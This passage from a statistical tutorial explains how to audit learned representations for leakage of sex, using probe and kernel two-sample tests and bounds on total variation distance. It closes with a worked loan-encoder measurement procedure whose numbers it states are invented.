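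If the two groups have nearly equal outcome rates, overall alignment reduces accuracy only slightly and does not conflict with equalized odds. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that it leads to equal total error rates if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. Unlike overall alignment, equalized odds measures errors against the recorded outcome, so if past discrimination affected who got a high-paying job or an arrest record, a predictor can satisfy equalized odds by reproducing that discrimination.

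Overall alignment also covers every predictor built on Z, while within-class alignment covers only predictors of the outcome it was designed for. And overall alignment does not need outcome labels, which are sometimes unavailable for the population where the model will operate.

### Running both tests within classes

Both kinds of test work within outcome classes with small changes:

1. Separate the records by outcome.
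2. In each class, train a probe or a kernel on some of the records and hold out the rest.
3. Compute the statistic for each class, such as balanced accuracy or the estimate of MMD².
4. Shuffle the group labels many times, but only among people with the same outcome, and recompute the statistics.
5. Either compute a p-value for each class, or add up the statistics and compute a single p-value.

Step 4 is essential because shuffling labels among everyone would give women and men about the same outcome rates in the shuffled data. The auditor would then be comparing the true statistic with statistics from a different population. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) computes the single p-value from the restricted shuffles in the usual way.

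An auditor who computes two p-values should reject only if at least one is 2.5% or lower, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) splits the permitted error between outcome classes in the same way to extend a fairness guarantee to equalized odds.

The main drawback of measuring leakage within each outcome class is the smaller sample. Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 women, 11% of them high earners, and 2,000 men, 30% of them high earners, roughly the proportions in Adult. By the harmonic-mean rule, the full sample is equivalent to 1,333 people per group, but the 110 high-earning women and 600 high-earning men are equivalent to only 186 per group.

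If Z is a single number whose mean differs by 0.1 standard deviations between the sexes in each class, the power is:

| Comparison | People per group (equivalent) | Power at 5% | Power at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 186 | 25% | 16% |
| Low earners | 1,088 | 75% | 65% |
| Both classes, combined statistic | 1,274 | 81% | |

The combined statistic is a weighted average of the two differences in means. It recovers most of the lost power if the differences have the same sign, but differences with opposite signs can cancel. Adding the MMD² values avoids cancellation because the true values are never negative.

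Comparing means alone can also miss within-class leakage. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues retrained a network's last layer until women and men with the same outcome had the same average score. The equalized-odds gap rose from 5.5 points to 8.1 because the distributions of scores still differed in shape.

With only a few outcome classes, the tests within each class are ordinary two-sample tests, and permutation keeps its exact cap on false positives. Continuous outcomes, such as exact income, are much harder. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor has only one person at each value of a continuous outcome and has to assume that people with similar values have similar distributions of Z. It cites a proof that any test that caps false positives at 5% for every continuous distribution has at most 5%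 power against every continuous alternative.

The auditor can group similar incomes into bins and shuffle within each bin. In a wide bin, the men may earn more than the women, and this difference in income can look like leakage. Narrow bins reduce this problem but contain fewer people, which can lower the test's power. Chen and colleagues show that the loss can be modest. If the distributions change smoothly with the outcome, even bins of two people reduce power by at most a constant factor compared with the best possible test.

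### When the link between outcome and attribute changes

Overall leakage depends on the outcome rates in the population, so it can change even if the encoder does not. Suppose the first encoder, for which P = Q, is applied to a population in which half of the women and half of the men are high earners. If people with the same sex and outcome get the same codes as before, 62.5% of the women and 33.3% of the men now have code 1. TV rises from 0 to 0.29, and the best probe's balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 64.6%. The second encoder's overall TV falls from 0.32 to 0, while within-class leakage stays the same for both encoders.

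Parikh and colleagues observed the same pattern after training encoders on data with equal outcome rates. As they increased the difference in rates in the test data, the parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points with overall alignment and from 1 to 32 points with within-class alignment. The equalized-odds gap stayed low with within-class alignment, falling from 5 points to 3.

A similar change affects the Adult results for MMD-B-Fair. Deka and Sutherland used a chi-squared test to check whether the outcome and the protected attribute were independent in each part of their data. A larger statistic is stronger evidence of a link.

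| Data | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 238.5 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS | 5.3 | 20.9 |
| Heritage Health | 1,606.9 | 8,260.8 |

The statistic was 1,177.9 in the Adult training data and 0.0 in the test data. A value of 0.0 means that women and men had the same share of high earners. This almost never happens by chance in a random split, so someone probably balanced the test set.

For the equalized-odds version of MMD-B-Fair, Deka and Sutherland minimized the sum of the powers of two tests, one among high earners and one among low earners. This version had the best combination of accuracy and fairness on Adult. On COMPAS and Heritage Health, where the link persisted in the test data, it did about as well as the overall version and sIPM.

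The theory predicts an advantage on Adult, because within-class alignment still holds when outcome rates change. But the balanced test set also makes the probe results for this version hard to interpret. If an encoder has no within-class leakage, P and Q are equal in that test set, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. A probe on the same encoder could reach a balanced accuracy of up to 60% in the original census population, where outcome rates differ by about 20 points.

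The equalized-odds version had parity gaps of 4 to 18 points on the five unseen medical conditions, compared with 13 to 34 for the overall version, and the two were about equally accurate. Neither version has a guarantee for new outcomes. The equalized-odds gaps may be smaller because age and the risk of death are strongly linked in Heritage Health, so the overall version has to both hide and preserve almost the same differences.

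An auditor who knows each group's outcome rates in the population where the encoder will be used can estimate overall leakage there in advance. The auditor weights the records in each group to match those rates, then uses the same weights to train the probe and compute its balanced accuracy. The estimate is valid only if people with the same sex and outcome have the same distribution of Z in both populations.

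## What a test result allows one to conclude

A two-sample test result only allows one to reject or fail to reject P = Q. Neither outcome shows whether a representation is safe or harmful to release, because a company also needs to know how much a recipient could do with the leakage in it. To judge this, an auditor has to know how large the total variation distance (TV) between the groups could be.

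### When a test does not reject

An auditor can work out in advance the smallest leakage that an accuracy test would probably detect. With equal groups and n held-out vectors in total, setting the test's power to 80% gives

ε ≈ (1.645 + 0.842) / (2√n) = 1.24/√n,

where ½ + ε is the probe's true accuracy and 0.842 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. A probe with this accuracy implies a TV of at least 2ε.

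| Held-out vectors | Smallest true accuracy detected 80% of the time | Implied TV |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.3% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 53.9% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 50.4% | 0.008 |

If a test on 1,000 vectors does not reject, the probe's true accuracy is probably below 54%, but it could easily be 52%. Once the data have been collected, a confidence limit is more informative than the power calculated in advance. An observed accuracy of 50.5% on 1,000 vectors has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 53.1%. Both calculations apply only to what this probe has learned, so a better probe might still find much more leakage.

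The power of a kernel test depends on the form of the difference, so it has no equally simple formula. The auditor can instead estimate the power by planting a difference of known size. For example, the auditor could draw two random groups of men, add 0.1 standard deviations to the same entry of every vector in the second group, and run the test. If that entry is normally distributed and independent of the others, the planted difference has a TV of 0.04. Over many random draws, the share in which the test rejects estimates its power against this kind of difference, but not against others.

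Parikh and colleagues used a stricter rule in part of their X-ray study. They trained probes to predict sex from a model's disease score among patients with the same outcome. A model passed only if the upper confidence limit for the probes' AUC was at most 0.55. All three training runs for edema passed, with AUCs of 0.510 to 0.515 and upper limits of 0.540 to 0.545. The three runs for an enlarged heart had almost the same AUCs, 0.514 to 0.516, but all failed because their upper limits were 0.557 to 0.559. An enlarged heart is the rarer condition, so the wider intervals probably reflect fewer positive cases. A small sample makes a model less likely to pass this rule, but more likely to pass one that only requires a test not to reject the hypothesis of no leakage.

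### When a test rejects

Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same distribution of anything. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, recall Friedman's point, made when he proposed classifier tests, that with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the test will reject P = Q however small the difference is. According to the table, 100,000 held-out vectors are enough to detect an accuracy of 50.4%. If no better probe exists, the largest parity gap any lender could create is then 0.8 percentage points.

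The p-value does not measure the size of the difference either. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of driving records to test whether two versions of a self-driving car faced similar traffic. On synthetic data, its classifier was 53.1% accurate for a small shift and 64.9% for a large one. The p-value was 0.012 both times, about the smallest value that 80 shuffles can give.

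They therefore base decisions on a lower confidence limit for the accuracy. If this limit is below 51%, they treat the two sets as equivalent. If it is above 60%, they conclude that the sets differ almost everywhere. They search for the particular situations that one set contains more often only when the limit is between these values. They chose 51% because it is just above 50.6%, the accuracy above which a one-sided test rejects chance for their test sets of about 20,000 records. An auditor of leakage would need a threshold based on harm rather than on chance.

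A representation with a small TV can still violate some people's privacy. The encoder described earlier, which reveals the sex of 1% of people with certainty, has a TV of only 0.01. No lender could use it to create a parity gap of more than one percentage point, but those people have completely lost the privacy of their sex. An auditor concerned about privacy should also check how accurate the probe is when it is most confident.

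### A lower bound from a probe

Let a be the share of held-out women whom the probe labels "woman", and b the share of men who get the same label. The difference a − b estimates a quantity that cannot exceed TV. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error:

lower bound on TV = a − b − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n_women + b(1 − b)/n_men].

For large samples, the probability that this bound exceeds the true TV is at most 5%. If the bound is negative, the auditor reports zero. Suppose a probe predicts "woman" for 54% of 5,000 women and 50% of 5,000 men, a balanced accuracy of 52%. The estimated difference is 0.04 and the margin is 0.016, so TV is at least 0.024 with 95% confidence.

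The formula relies on a normal approximation. Lu and colleagues also give a bound that holds at every sample size for groups of equal size. It subtracts √[ln(20)/(2n)] from the accuracy, or 1.2 percentage points for these 10,000 vectors, which lowers the bound on TV to 0.016.

Neither margin accounts for the randomness of training. With different starting weights or training data, the auditor would have obtained a different probe. The lower bound is still valid, since this holds for any probe that the auditor fixes before seeing the held-out data. But a difference of one point between two encoders may come from the probes. Lu and colleagues therefore also report how much the accuracy varies when they retrain the classifier.

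The cutoff for predicting "woman" can determine whether the bound is above zero. In an example from Michel and Näf, P is a normal distribution in 12 dimensions, and Q is the same except that 1% of its points come from a cluster some distance away. The true TV is about 0.0097. They trained a random forest and applied it to 10,000 new points from each distribution.

| Cutoff | Points from P assigned to Q | Points from Q assigned to Q | p-value |
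|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0009 |

With the usual cutoff, noise from the classifier's guesses about the ordinary points hides the signal from the cluster. With a cutoff of 0.7, the classifier assigns only 88 points to Q, 75 of them correctly. Balanced accuracy is still only 50.3%, but the margin of error is much smaller because a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are close to zero.

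An auditor who tried many cutoffs on the held-out data and kept the best would overstate the leakage. Michel and Näf derive a second bound that accounts for the search over all cutoffs. In this example, this bound is 0.0022, while the bound with the cutoff fixed at 0.5 is zero.

### A lower bound from a kernel

An MMD also implies a lower bound on TV if the kernel is bounded. The MMD equals the largest difference in mean between the groups for any function f of length 1 in the kernel's feature space. If k(x, x) ≤ 1 for every x, such a function always lies between −1 and 1. The means of a function with that range can differ by at most 2 × TV, so

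TV ≥ MMD/2.

Gaussian kernels allow a slightly better bound because they are never negative. The part of P that exceeds Q and the part of Q that exceeds P both have a total probability of TV. Rescaled to a total of 1, these parts are two distributions P′ and Q′, and MMD(P, Q) = TV × MMD(P′, Q′). With similarities between 0 and 1, the squared MMD of any two distributions is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Therefore

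TV ≥ MMD/√2.

For the four-code encoder with the same-code kernel, MMD² is 0.0024 and the MMD is 0.049. The two lower bounds on TV are 0.024 and 0.035, and the true TV is 0.04. To allow for sampling error when P ≠ Q, the auditor can subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimate of MMD² before taking the square root.

The bound can be extremely loose. In the earlier example, where one entry of Z reveals everyone's sex and the other is noise, TV is 1, but the median-width Gaussian kernel gives an MMD² of 0.00006 and a bound of 0.005. A decision tree's accuracy on the same vectors gives a bound close to 1. An auditor can use a kernel test to decide whether the groups differ and still report the probe's bound as the measure of how much they differ.

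### Testing against a tolerance

In closeness testing, the null hypothesis is that the distance between P and Q is at most some tolerance t, so rejecting it means the leakage is larger than the auditor is willing to accept.

The test in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* uses the rescaled MMD mentioned earlier, called NAMMD. For a Gaussian kernel,

NAMMD = MMD² / [4 − mean k(woman, other woman) − mean k(man, other man)].

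The rescaled distance ranges from 0 to 1. Its denominator is smaller when the vectors within each group are similar to one another, so the same MMD² gives a larger distance. This reflects the paper's finding that the same MMD² is easier to detect in that case.

Shuffling the labels can't provide the threshold for this test. The hypothesis allows P and Q to differ, so the shuffled groups do not represent what the auditor would see if it were true. The test instead uses the fact that the estimate is approximately normal when P ≠ Q. It rejects when the estimate exceeds

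t + 1.645 × s/√n,

where n is the number of vectors per group and s/√n is the estimated standard error.

One experiment compared the NAMMD test with an older test based on total variation (TV). The data came from five benchmark datasets, each reduced to 50 possible values, and the true TV was always 0.2 above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average power was 93% for NAMMD and 80% for the older test. With a tolerance of 0.7, both reached about 99%. NAMMD's average advantage over plain MMD with the same kernel was smaller, at most about 3 percentage points.

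A TV tolerance of 0.1 allows a parity gap of up to 10 percentage points, but a NAMMD of 0.1 has no such direct interpretation. The paper suggests setting the NAMMD tolerance to the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For instance, a company could use the distance between applicants from two consecutive years, if it considers that difference harmless.

The paper interprets a failure to reject as meaning that the distance is within the tolerance t. That is only safe if the test has high power. By the paper's formula, about 61/(NAMMD − t)² vectors per group are sufficient for 80% power, or 6,100 if the distance exceeds the tolerance by 0.1. Most tests need fewer, because this is a worst-case guarantee. To show that the distance is within the tolerance, the auditor should reverse the test and require the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors to be below t.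 Even that result holds only for the chosen kernel, because two distributions can have a small MMD and a TV of 1.

### Certifying an upper bound

All the bounds on TV so far are lower bounds, because neither a probe nor a kernel test can rule out a better way of separating the groups. An upper bound has to account for every possible probe, which is feasible if the auditor knows the densities of P and Q.

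Balunović and colleagues designed fair normalizing flows to make those densities computable. An ordinary network may send many inputs to the same vector, and finding all of them is intractable. A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so each vector z comes from exactly one input x. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the density of the original records separately for women and men.
2. Train two flows, one for each sex, so that the distributions of their outputs are as similar as possible.
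3. For a given z, run each flow backwards to find the woman's record and the man's record that would produce it. Multiply each record's density by a factor for how much the flow stretches or compresses space there. The results are p(z) and q(z).
4. Apply the best possible probe, which names the group with the higher density, to a large sample and estimate TV from its answers.
5. Report (1 + TV)/2 as the highest balanced accuracy that any probe can reach, after adding a margin for sampling error.

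Step 5 needs about 22,000 vectors per group for a margin of 0.02 on TV with 95% confidence. The company also has to know each person's sex to encode their record, because there are two flows.

On the Adult dataset, the certified maximum accuracy was 61.1%, and a neural network trained as an adversary reached 59.6%. Three adversarially trained encoders had no such certificate. On one, an adversary of the kind used in training scored 50.0%, but another scored 85.2% after a simple preprocessing step.

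The certificate depends on the accuracy of the density estimates in step 1. If each group's estimated density is within a TV of η of its true density, the true TV between the groups can exceed the certified one by up to 2η, and Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that η is often impossible to compute. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) objects that a guarantee on η requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the density can change.

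They avoid density estimation by using an encoder with a finite number of outputs. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same vector. The auditor then only has to count the women and men in each cell and allow for sampling error. A simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the idea. With k cells there are 2^k − 2 sets of cells that a probe could label "woman", leaving out none and all of them. With 95% confidence, the true difference between the groups exceeds the observed one by no more than

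√[ln((2^k − 2)/0.05) × (1/n_women + 1/n_men)/2]

for all of these sets at once. If the four-code encoder's observed TV is 0.04, the upper bound is 0.115 with 1,000 people per group and 0.064 with 10,000. This bound needs no assumption about the distributions, but the people must be a random sample that played no part in building the tree.

### Certified and measured values

Parikh and colleagues trained flows on five tabular datasets and reported both their adversary's balanced accuracy and the certified maximum, which the table shows side by side.

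| Data | Overall alignment: measured | Certified | Within-class alignment: measured | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Dutch census | 50% | 51% | 60% | 56% |
| Communities | 51% | 54% | 64% | 55% |
| Taiwan credit | 50% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| COMPAS | 52% | 56% | 52% | 60% |

Three measured values exceed their limits with within-class alignment, and none do with overall alignment. This is most likely because the two columns refer to different comparisons. The within-class certificates appear to limit a probe that compares people with the same outcome, while the adversary's accuracy is measured across everyone.

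A limit for everyone also has to include the overall leakage that comes from different outcome rates. With π_P and π_Q as the groups' outcome rates, as before, the overall TV is at most

|π_P − π_Q| × TV(P₁, P₀) + the larger of the two within-class TVs.

Since TV(P₁, P₀) cannot exceed 1, overall balanced accuracy can be at most 65.5% for Adult, 77% for the Dutch census and 82% for the communities. The measured accuracies of 58%, 60% and 64% are well below these limits.

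One certificate does appear to fail. Parikh and colleagues also tried other input features and density networks. For one version on the credit data, with overall alignment and an extended set of features, the computed TV was 0.025, but the best probe had an AUC of 0.58. AUC can exceed (1 + TV)/2, though not by much. At every cutoff, the shares of the two groups that get a given label differ by at most TV, which limits the AUC to

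½ + TV − TV²/2,

or 0.525 in this case. The test set has 6,000 records, so the standard error of the AUC is only about 0.008. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the choice of the best of five probes. The density estimates were probably too inaccurate for the larger set of features, which is the weakness that Jovanović and colleagues describe.

### Threats to validity

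Testing a classifier or kernel on its training data produces false positives, even if the classifier is too simple to memorize the labels. Suppose Z has 512 independent entries, P = Q, and the auditor has 500 vectors per group. By chance, the two group averages will be about 1.4 standard deviations apart. A classifier that assigns each vector to the nearer average will score about 76% on these same vectors, although its accuracy on new vectors is 50%.

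Reusing the encoder's training data can cause the opposite error. An encoder trained to hide sex may hide it better for people in its training data than for new people. An auditor should therefore test it on people outside that data, as Parikh and colleagues did.

The edema test set contains 35,078 images from only 12,551 patients. No patient appears in more than one part of the data, but images of the same patient are still not independent evidence. If the images were independent, an accuracy above 50.4% would be significant. If, for each patient, a probe is either right about all the images or wrong about all of them, the threshold is at least 50.7%. The auditor can use one image per patient or treat patients as the unit of analysis, as in the earlier example with five speakers.

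If P = Q and an auditor runs five independent probes at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will reject this hypothesis. With 1,000 held-out vectors, the highest of the five accuracies will average 51.8%. To account for this, the auditor can choose one probe using only the training data, or divide the significance level by the number of probes. They can also use the highest accuracy as the statistic in a permutation test, provided they recompute it across all five probes after each shuffle.

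Choosing the encoder with the lowest measured leakage tends to understate its leakage, because that encoder probably benefited from luck. Parikh and colleagues' main results use the features and density network with the lowest probe AUC. On the credit data, the probe AUCs of the four versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.58. An auditor should measure the selected encoder again on data from new people.

**Repeated releases.** Some encoders hide information by adding random noise, but someone who receives several vectors for the same image can average out the noise. In an exploratory part of the X-ray study, three such encoders passed when the probes were given one vector per image, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, but failed an audit of repeated releases. The audit therefore has to use everything a recipient could collect.

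### A measurement procedure

Suppose a company has trained an encoder on loan applications and wants to release the vectors. All the numbers below are invented.

1. **Set a tolerance.** The company decides that no lender should be able to create a parity gap of more than 10 points by sex, so TV must be at most 0.10. If it also cared about equalized odds, it would repeat the steps below within each outcome class.

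2. **Collect new people.** It takes one vector from each of 4,000 women and 6,000 men whom the encoder has never seen. It randomly assigns half of each group to training and half to testing.

3. **Check the sample size.** The company plans one probe test and one kernel test, each at the 2.5% level. With 2,000 women and 3,000 men in the test set, balanced accuracy has a standard error of ¼√(1/2,000 + 1/3,000) = 0.72 points if P = Q. The probe test will detect a true accuracy of 50% + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.72 = 52.0% with 80% probability. That corresponds to a TV of 0.04, well below the tolerance, so the sample is large enough.

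4. **Train on the first half.** The company trains several kinds of probe, giving women more weight to balance the groups, and selects one by cross-validation. It also trains a deep kernel for these group sizes. Then it freezes both.

5. **Test once on the second half.** The probe labels 1,080 of the 2,000 women and 1,440 of the 3,000 men "woman". These shares are 54% and 48%, so balanced accuracy is 53%. None of 9,999 shuffles of the labels gives a higher accuracy, so p = 0.0001. The kernel test gives p = 0.002. Both reject P = Q.

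6. **Calculate the size.** The probe's estimate of TV is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.0144. Using 1.96 standard errors because there are two tests, TV is at least 0.032. The kernel's estimate of MMD² is 0.0030 with a standard error of 0.0010, which gives a weaker lower bound of 0.023.

7. **Compare with the tolerance.** The representation leaks sex, and a lender could create a parity gap of at least 3 points. The data do not show that the gap could exceed 10 points. They do not show that it couldn't, either. The upper confidence limit of 0.088 applies to this probe alone, and another probe might separate the groups better.

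8. **Certify an upper bound if the release depends on it.** The company has also built a decision tree, without using the test set, that gives each applicant one of eight codes. In the test set, the largest difference between women and men over all sets of codes is 0.035. With k = 8, the margin is √[ln(254/0.05) × (1/2,000 + 1/3,000)/2] = 0.060. With 95% confidence, no predictor that uses only the codes can have a parity gap above 9.5 points among applicants from this population. The company can release the codes within its tolerance, but not yet the original vectors. It should first check how well the codes predict repayment, because eight codes contain far less information than the vectors.
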